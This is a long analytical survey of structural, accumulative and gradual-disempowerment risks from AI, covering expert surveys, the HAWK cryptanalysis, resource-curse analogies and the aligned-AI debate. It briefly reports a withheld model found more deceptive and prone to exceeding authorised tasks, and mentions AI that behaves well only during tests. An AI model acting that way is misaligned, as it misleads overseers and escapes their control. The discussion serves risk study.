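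Several researchers replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. John Wentworth associated the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes pointed out that everybody calls what happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant an accident, and that the official commission on it assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

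Byrnes also defended the distinction itself. He said newcomers often assume that a warning about AI killing everyone must be about somebody who wants that to happen, and they need a word for the case in which nobody does. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident. He later clarified that he objected less to the two words than to treating them as the only options.

Much of this dispute is about what "accident" connotes, and Shah's and Byrnes's examples show that we can call something an accident and still blame someone for it. The examples don't refute Krueger's more substantial point, that people sometimes foresee harm and accept it without wanting it. Law already has terms, such as recklessness and negligence, for cases between harm that somebody wanted and harm that nobody could foresee.

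In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort large-scale risks from AI into six types by who is accountable, and two of these types fall in this middle ground. In "willful indifference", AI's creators knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. The "diffusion of responsibility" covers harm from technology for which no single group is primarily accountable, and here they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

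Their real example of diffuse responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. No single algorithm needed to be faulty for this to happen. The case did involve a wrongdoer, since a trader named Navinder Sarao later pleaded guilty to market manipulation, and US authorities held that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. But his orders could hardly have had such an effect without a market full of fast programs reacting to one another.

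Critch and Russell also invent a slower example. Employers start using a freely available algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some begin to steal. The police, who use the same algorithm, arrest more of the unemployed, and each arrest confirms the predictions. An engineer who tested the algorithm only for accuracy would find that it was improving.

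### Why Google DeepMind sets structural risk aside

Shah later led a large paper on safety at the AI company Google DeepMind, with Dafoe among his co-authors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk of severe harm into four areas according to the measures that would reduce it. Misuse keeps roughly its usual meaning. The paper splits what others call accidents into misalignment and mistakes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the AI does not know that harm will follow, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance.

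The fourth area is structural risk. It covers harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems. Changing only one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented these harms.

This is a stricter form of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test. They consider whether the level of risk would fall much, while DeepMind considers whether one change would have prevented the harm. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes, but a different decision about the brake would have prevented it, so it is probably not a structural risk under DeepMind's definition. The stricter definition suits a company that wants to know which problems it can solve by itself. It also leaves out many cases in which competition leads a developer to cut corners.

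Shah and colleagues then exclude structural risks from the paper's scope. They describe these risks as a much bigger category than the others, in which each risk often needs its own solution. Developers are also poorly placed to provide the solutions, which often require new norms or institutions. The paper also excludes mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe harm from them unlikely.

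One of the fuller safety plans from a leading developer omits structural risks because they are hard for a developer to address, and nothing in it suggests that they are small. The technical work may still help indirectly, because governments can impose loosely worded rules if developers can reliably train models to follow them. But someone other than the developer would have to decide on the rules.

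### HAWK: a changed assumption

A 2026 episode in cryptography shows a background condition changing without malfunction or misuse. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let people check that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

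On 28 July the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its models had found a much better attack. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relied on, which effectively halved the length of its keys. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the supervising researcher was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

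HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to a timeline in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026). Anthropic had told them about the attack in June, so they had had more than a day to think about it. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored HAWK's security but removed most of its efficiency advantage over its rivals.

If Anthropic had left HAWK alone, someone else would probably still have broken it, perhaps soon, because many people were trying. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The university also reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, though that person may have known that an attack existed, which Ducas says makes the last step easier.

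Two years of review are now weaker evidence that a cryptographic method is secure. Cryptographers trust a method largely because capable people have tried to break it and failed. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an assessment on a cryptography blog, explains that too few people have studied even the older mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography to be certain that no good attacks remain. The attack on HAWK used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. If a method survived review when expert attention was scarce, that record is weaker evidence once such attention becomes plentiful.

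Easier access to scrutiny through AI can also make cryptography safer. In June a group of researchers had published what looked like a far more damaging attack on HAWK. Saarinen spent about two days implementing it with AI models, and his experiments pointed to a faulty assumption in the attack. He expects security to improve, because AI cannot find bugs that aren't there. Cong Ling, one of the researchers behind the June attack, was more alarmed. He announced an era of "Post-AI Cryptography" and imagined a worst case in which AI breaks every system people have designed.

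Checking the results may become the new bottleneck. In the same announcement, Anthropic described an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

HAWK therefore supports the claim that AI can change the conditions that present estimates depend on. It is not an example of structural harm, because nobody had deployed the method and the review process caught the flaw as intended. NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn. Harm would be more likely with a cipher already in use that few experts have examined, and Anthropic believes that many such ciphers exist.

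### A model that OpenAI held back

Competition does not always overcome caution, and in September 2026 OpenAI, a leading developer, held back a finished model on safety grounds. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

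This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe never made that version. They argued that competition puts pressure on decisions, and a company can resist pressure. This was also a fairly easy case, because customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so commercial interest and caution both favored delay. OpenAI also had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

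### What 272 experts expected

No one can count structural catastrophes, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts how severe they expected different risks to be in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

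The experts considered 24 types of risk over five years, rating severity only in areas where they had relevant knowledge. For each type they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this for a business-as-usual scenario and for one in which organisations and governments take practical, cost-effective measures. These five risks ranked highest under business as usual:

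| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Two of the top five risks, competitive dynamics and the concentration of power, are largely structural. The experts rated them about the same as weapons and cyberattacks, a category that covers deliberate use. Multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another, were not in the top five. The top five scores differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, and their intervals overlap, so the exact order means little.

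The experts judged some structural risks easier to reduce than others. With practical measures in place, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 7% for competitive dynamics but only to 11% for the concentration of power. Part of the drop for competitive dynamics may come from the study's design. The scenario with practical measures assumes that organisations and governments make an effort, and the main worry about competition is that it will stop them from doing so.

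The percentages should be treated with caution. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants specialize in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that 79% of them came from Europe or North America. In earlier research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters did. The survey's threshold for catastrophe is also low compared with the harm transformative AI might cause, since sixteen thefts the size of the Binance one would together reach it.

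The ranking's 24 categories also present some causes as alternatives when they may be parts of one chain of events, a problem one would expect from Clarke and Whittlestone's argument. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so an expert who imagines a rushed release that ends in a cyberattack could count it under competition, dangerous capabilities or weapons. Saeri and colleagues add that participants may have found sudden harms, such as attacks, easier to picture at the catastrophic level than gradual social and economic change.

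## Accumulated harm: catastrophe built from present problems

The experts in that survey rated each risk separately, but risks that would not cause a catastrophe alone could cause one together. This possibility is the strongest rival to the argument in premises, because it explains how today's problems could lead to the worst outcomes without any new kind of risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gave an early version of the idea, arguing that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh (2024) developed it into a full account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

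### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning the Earth into a paperclip factory. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's capacity to absorb, contain and recover from harm. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

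She reaches the second hypothesis through systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance, such as a software bug, starts in one place and spreads to whatever depends on it. It may then grow, for instance when one AI system's errors become another's data. If the whole system has meanwhile come close to a threshold, another small disturbance can change it abruptly and completely.

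A simplified power grid shows how a threshold works. Suppose ten lines share a city's load equally, and each shuts down if it has to carry more than 100 units. If each carries 80 and one fails, the other nine carry about 89 each, and nobody loses power. If each carries 90, the other nine carry exactly 100 and stay on. If each carries 91, the other nine would have to carry about 101, so they all shut down. A rise in demand of about 1%, from 90 to 91 units per line, is enough to turn a harmless failure into a citywide blackout.

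The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh finds the same pattern in financial crises. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its troubles did not lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves had fallen too far. She infers that some accumulative risks will build up without a warning accident that could rouse the public. She therefore recommends something like the stress tests central banks use to estimate how banks would cope with a hypothetical shock.

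The two hypotheses can also both be true. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to Vredenburgh, point out that AI systems might accumulate power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once.

### The "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its components. It is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life.

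Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible (manipulation). Criminals hack household devices and use them to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people cannot tell whether a message from a friend is genuine (insecurity). Both democracies and dictatorships practise mass surveillance, and citizens censor themselves (surveillance and the erosion of trust). Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc (economic destabilisation). AI systems also subject some groups to unwarranted scrutiny and leave people little privacy (rights infringement).

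Humanity could survive any one of these. The collapse comes when they interact:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts disrupt essential services, and financial markets that AI had already destabilised crash.
3. Riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Small errors in AI systems grow under the strain and spread to healthcare and communications.
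5. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.
6. So many systems have failed together that civilisation may never recover.

The early steps are the most believable, since cyberattacks and market crashes already happen. The last step has the least support. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which quickly grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. But societies recovered from the worst of it, so it is at least as good an example of resilience.

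Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step from a first failure to a permanent collapse, including the failure to recover, must be justified separately. People live in many places and circumstances, and some could probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, five steps have to follow the cyberattack. If each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be about 17%. At 40% each, it would be about 1%. These figures are illustrative, and other sequences could end equally badly, but the estimate depends heavily on steps for which there is hardly any evidence.

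Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as an advantage because it helps people identify what to monitor, and she hopes that computer simulations will refine the hypothesis. She has not yet run any, and she leaves open where the thresholds lie. Until somebody can estimate them, the hypothesis is hard to test, because ten calm years might mean either that society is healthy or that it is close to a threshold.

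### Between extrapolation and a difference in kind

The perfect storm consists of today's problems made worse. In Kasirzadeh's account, the harm from a cyberattack depends on how much people trust their government, how stable the markets are, and how many other systems are already failing. Someone who projected each problem separately and added up the results could therefore miss the collapse, even if every projection were right.

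The scenario depends on a change in background conditions, because it requires society to lose resilience. But it gives little support to the premise that harm can occur without any system failing, since criminals, propagandists and faulty software cause much of the damage.

Accumulated harm gives mixed results on the three tests for a difference in kind. Its route to catastrophe is new only as a whole, because present failures contain most of the steps but not the full sequence. It clearly differs in kind on correction, because the governments, markets and shared sources of information that usually contain a crisis would have lost much of their power to do so.

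The scenario most resembles ordinary risk on the remedy test. Greatly strengthening present safeguards, such as computer security and privacy protection, would help keep society below the threshold, just as lower demand would protect the power lines. But it is difficult to get people to apply enough of these safeguards. Vredenburgh notes that each decision to adopt one more AI system adds very little risk, so a regulator who judges systems one at a time may never find a reason for caution, even if the decisions together are dangerous.

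Accumulated harm is therefore not fully different in kind from present AI problems. If it is the main danger, then work on today's fraud, bias and insecurity also helps prevent catastrophe, provided that somebody tracks the total harm.

### Modelling and measuring the build-up

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tried to make such scenarios more concrete by describing six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from one agent or many, and drawing a flowchart from hazard to harm for each. "Gradual loss of control", the paper's version of accumulative risk, is the only one of the six that is both non-linear and defined by many agents interacting. In its flowchart, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers until people cannot afford basic needs. Chin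 considers it hard to intervene early in this sequence because people largely want capable AI, so most measures would have to come later, in how society adopts AI and supports those who lose work.

Chin's historical parallel is the flash crash of 2010. The crash took only minutes, but the move to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. It is a good precedent for a slow build-up with a sudden end, but a poor one for irreversible collapse, since the market quickly recovered.

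The flowcharts are qualitative and include no probabilities. Chin also models each risk separately, while acknowledging that real risks may combine in a "polycrisis". The flowcharts therefore leave out the interactions at the centre of Kasirzadeh's account.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from an organisation based in Beijing, compares the evidence for five areas of risk with their severity:

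| Area of risk | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing rapidly | Substantial actual harm |
| Reliability of information | False and synthetic content still spreading | Substantial actual harm, reaching further |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses | Increasing harm, potentially significant |
| Social and structural change | Effects on jobs, education and thinking still emerging | Limited current harm, accumulating over time |
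| Catastrophic and existential | Mainly capability tests and expert judgment | Some actual harm emerging, potentially severe |

The report cites two findings on social and structural harms. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. The second finding is better evidence of cause and effect because it comes from an experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with an AI tutor that could give them the answers did better in mathematics practice, but once they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI.

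If effects like these persist, fewer people will be able to take over when an AI system fails, which would reduce resilience. Neither finding measures resilience directly, though, and neither do incident counts. The report cites a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monitor collects media reports, so part of the rise may reflect greater coverage. Even a complete count of incidents would not measure resilience, just as a count of failed power lines would not show how much load the others were carrying. The report also leaves out military AI, although Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in war.

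Some accumulating harm might never appear in an incident database. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the person finds it harder to consider any other view. It would be hard to show that the assistant was responsible, because loneliness may lead a person to use it more, and using it may also make them lonelier. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and also note studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

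### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Other critics, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, have since repeated Kate Crawford's charge that such warnings distract from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* likewise urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the fear of extinction belongs largely to wealthy groups in the global North, who may overlook actual suffering in the South.

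Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, reply that present and extreme harms have common causes. They had both helped organise a public statement that year on the risk of extinction from AI. The first cause they name is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. A health system's algorithm used past spending as a measure of need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less money had been spent. The second is pressure to deploy AI quickly with little accountability. Dutch tax officials relied on AI-generated risk profiles in the name of efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty. To reduce both kinds of harm, they recommend measures including independent audits and human oversight of critical decisions.

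A common cause is a weaker connection between harms than the accumulation Kasirzadeh describes. If harms accumulate, compensating the Dutch families might help a little to prevent a catastrophe by restoring some trust in the state, but it would do nothing if the harms merely had a common cause. Harms with a common cause may also need different remedies. An auditor can find bias by comparing patients' records, but the same method would not reveal an AI system that behaved well only during tests.

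Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the critics' argument into premises and find it largely unsupported. They think ChatGPT's success explains the surge in AI investment better than talk of extinction does. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They accept that some trade-offs can exist, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the paper is not neutral, but its examples are easy to check.

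The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated different outcomes of AI. The table gives the average effect of the existential headlines compared with the control group:

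| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Asterisks mark effects that were statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypotheses. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 just missed significance (an adjusted *p* of 0.051, where the usual limit is 0.05), and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

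*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because participants read five headlines once, rather than years of news coverage, and could rate two dangers highly without choosing between them. A legislature with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget does have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the result as evidence about individuals, not institutions.

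Li and colleagues argue that vivid catastrophes and clearly identifiable incidents both draw attention away from harm that builds up through everyday use. If they are right, a regulator could follow every warning about superintelligence and investigate every reported fraud, and still not notice that society was becoming less able to withstand a shock.

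## Gradual disempowerment: what happens when institutions no longer need people

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, catastrophe comes because institutions break down, but it could also come while they all keep working. Companies could make record profits, tax revenue could rise and the courts could clear their backlogs, while these institutions need fewer and fewer people to run them and over time stop serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could bring this about without a sudden takeover or AI systems conspiring to seize power. This risk is the clearest case of one that comes from a changed relationship between AI and society, because nothing has to malfunction and nobody has to intend harm.

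### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, which build on one another:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They act explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they also supply the labour and thought on which the systems run.
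3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people's explicit actions will lose force too, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

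The argument depends mostly on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. A ruler who wants to impose an unjust tax needs clerks to assess it, police to collect it and a population that keeps working afterwards. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or tell a newspaper. No constitution lists this power, and people easily overlook it because every society has had it. It also helps protect the rights that constitutions do list. A government that cancelled an election today would risk a general strike, but a strike would put no pressure on a government that didn't need anyone's work.

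*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, questions whether institutions serve people as well today as the argument assumes. Kulveit and colleagues say they mean only that AI threatens whatever alignment now exists between institutions and human interests. The post raises the concern that a society already poor at recognising such problems may be unable to correct them. If so, the danger is greater, but AI is a smaller part of the cause.

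### The economy

People influence what companies produce mainly by spending what they earn. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year. Workers receive 60, owners of capital receive 40, and everyone spends their income. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, while workers' share falls to 10%. Workers now receive 100 units, so they are two-thirds richer. But companies now get only 10% of their revenue from workers, down from 60%, so they have much less reason to consider what workers want. If workers' share fell to 5% instead, they would receive 50 units and be poorer than before.

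Kulveit and colleagues call these outcomes relative and absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment might be quite comfortable, at least for a while. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, could become an existential catastrophe.

Drago and Laine (2025), in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, give three reasons wages could fall that far, all taken from the researcher Matthew Barnett. AI would add so much labour that capital would become the scarce input and earn most of the returns. Land and other inputs in fixed supply would also take a growing share of output as everything else multiplied. And because AI systems don't need food, competition with them could push wages below what a person needs to live. Drago and Laine also cite modelling by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages collapse once AI can do nearly every task. In another of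 the model's scenarios, however, automation stalls before the last tasks, and wages fall sharply and then recover. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether some valuable work remains that only people can do.

Drago and Laine expect large companies to replace their staff from the bottom up. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. At first, most companies would hire fewer graduates rather than fire anyone, which requires no announcement. Later, a recession or a bad quarter would give them a reason for layoffs, and as the systems improved, managers would lose their jobs too. In the last stage, which they admit is the most speculative, some boards would replace the chief executive. Regulation, unions and sceptical managers could all slow this, but a company that kept its staff while others didn't would risk losing customers to cheaper rivals.

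### The state that lives on AI revenue

According to Drago and Laine, governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that can do most work would remove the first reason, so those who control it would lose their incentive to invest in anyone else. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse".

If a finance ministry spends a billion dollars on schools today, it might raise the pupils' lifetime earnings by four billion. With taxes at 30%, the state eventually gets back 1.2 billion, more than it spent. Once AI does most of the work, the same schools might raise earnings by only half a billion, which returns 150 million. Spending the billion on power lines for data centres might instead add four billion to AI companies' taxable profits and return 1.2 billion. Even if every official in the ministry cares about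 children, schools will have become an expense rather than an investment, and will have to compete with every other expense.

The example treats the state as a business, but voters want schools whether or not schools pay for themselves, and in a democracy they can insist on them. That is why the second reason matters so much. Rulers who lose an election or face a crowd outside the palace have always had to wonder whether officials and soldiers would obey them. A ruler with automated offices and armed drones would depend less on their obedience.

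Competition between states could also put generous ones at a disadvantage. Drago and Laine borrow a historical example from McInnes and colleagues, who study how technology determines which forms of society can survive against rivals. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth spread more widely. AI might reverse this shift if it let a state win wars without its people's support.

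### What oil states show

Some states already depend on rents from a resource, usually oil, rather than on their citizens' work and taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states. Researchers have studied them for decades in connection with the "resource curse", the tendency of resource wealth to harm the country that has it.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of state revenue in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If AI taxes came to supply similar shares elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take that as a sign that the curse was taking hold. The sign would be ambiguous, because Norway and Congo have similar shares but very different living conditions.

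Even among autocracies, the results vary widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Eibl and Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and each had a single ruler from the 1970s on. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks this variation when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Its proposal, that governments tax AI use before they lose their incentive to share the proceeds, does not depend on that error.

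The evidence is stronger on how oil affects political power. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps start civil wars in poorer countries. By Ross's count, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. One analysis he cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. Prichard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with better data on government revenue.

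The usual explanation is that people who pay taxes demand something in return. A government with oil can keep taxes low, spend freely and avoid that demand. Scholars of the Middle East described this as "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution. Ross reports one of the few field experiments on the question, which involved 1,863 villagers in the Indonesian district of Blora. The researchers led some villagers to think of public money as their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Only the first group monitored officials more closely. An experiment in one district cannot establish how nations behave, but it does isolate the mechanism on which the AI argument depends.

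Other researchers dispute how general the curse is. Several studies found that a country's level of democracy does not change when its oil income rises or falls. Ross thinks both sides may be right, because a ruler may need many years of high revenue to entrench himself. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped some new democracies survive. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies despite producing a lot of oil. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, found that Guyana's enormous oil discovery had not transformed its politics as the theory predicts. Their *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* reports no consensus that the curse exists, but substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian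 rule. The reverse also seems to hold, judging by the title of *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*.

The best-supported finding is therefore that oil revenue helps autocrats stay in power. The evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is mixed. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government, but Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials since 1905, long before it found oil. A study they cite found that countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil avoided the political damage. This is reassuring for established democracies that grow rich on AI, but much less so for other countries.

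The effect could be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil wells need workers and eventually run dry, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. AI would keep improving, and it could replace officials and soldiers as well as taxpayers. Eibl and Hertog found that fear of revolt led several Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers with cheap drones and thorough surveillance would still have that fear.

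However, advanced AI differs from nationalized oil in that private companies own most of it. Ross found that oil states and other states were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979. After that, the other states became almost three times as likely to do so. He attributes the change to governments seizing the oil industry in the 1970s from foreign companies, which had kept most of the profits. A government that taxes private AI companies would depend on them much as it now depends on its working citizens, so it would not be independent in the way that an oil monarch is. If taxpayers gain a voice by paying, the companies would gain influence. Citizens would still lose influence, but to a corporate lobby rather than to a self-sufficient state, and competition law would be a more useful remedy than it is against an oil monarch.

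### Culture, and how the pressures combine

Culture is the least obvious of the three systems. Until recently, every story, joke, custom and political idea had to pass through human minds to survive. A belief that badly harmed everyone who held it would tend to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the work of making and spreading culture, and even to provide companionship. Ideas could then spread because they hold people's attention or suit AI systems, even if they harm the people who adopt them.

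Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the resources that support one person on a basic income might instead run a great many virtual beings, who might seem more sympathetic and morally better than the person. A culture shaped by AI could come to see supporting a "legacy human" as irresponsible. The prediction is strange and there is hardly any evidence for it, but it shows why votes and property might not protect people forever, since both depend on a shared belief that people are entitled to them.

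Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one system, their means of protecting themselves through other systems are also vulnerable. Voters could pass laws to protect jobs, and custom could make it shameful to buy from a company with no staff. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising. Weaker laws and friendlier public opinion then let them replace more people, which increases their profits again. Executives can drive this cycle without planning it, by lobbying for the next favourable rule, as companies have always done.

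### Would aligned AI prevent it?

In the same interview, Duvenaud argues that humanity could lose control even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' instructions. A small example shows how this could happen.

Suppose ten rival companies make the same product, which costs $100 with human staff and $60 with AI. Every owner would prefer to keep their staff if the other nine did too, but any owner who keeps staff while the others automate will go bankrupt. Each owner asks an honest, obedient AI system what to do, and each system correctly recommends automation. All ten companies dismiss their staff, an outcome no owner wanted, even though every system served its user.

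Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats alignment as the first of two phases. Humanity loses if it fails at alignment, but even if it succeeds, it still has to find a stable way for people to keep control of the future when AI is more capable and competitive in almost every field.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disagrees, arguing that the problem would be solved by truly "corrigible" AI, which works as an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than a sedan chair with bearers. People with such AI would not be competing against machines, because the machines' abilities would be their own.

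This is a good objection. A sufficiently capable adviser would tell each owner that all ten were about to make themselves worse off. It could also draft an agreement to keep the staff and propose a way to check that everyone complied. Competition law might forbid the agreement, but a government could impose the same terms. Better AI could make such traps easier to escape, at least for the people included in the deal.

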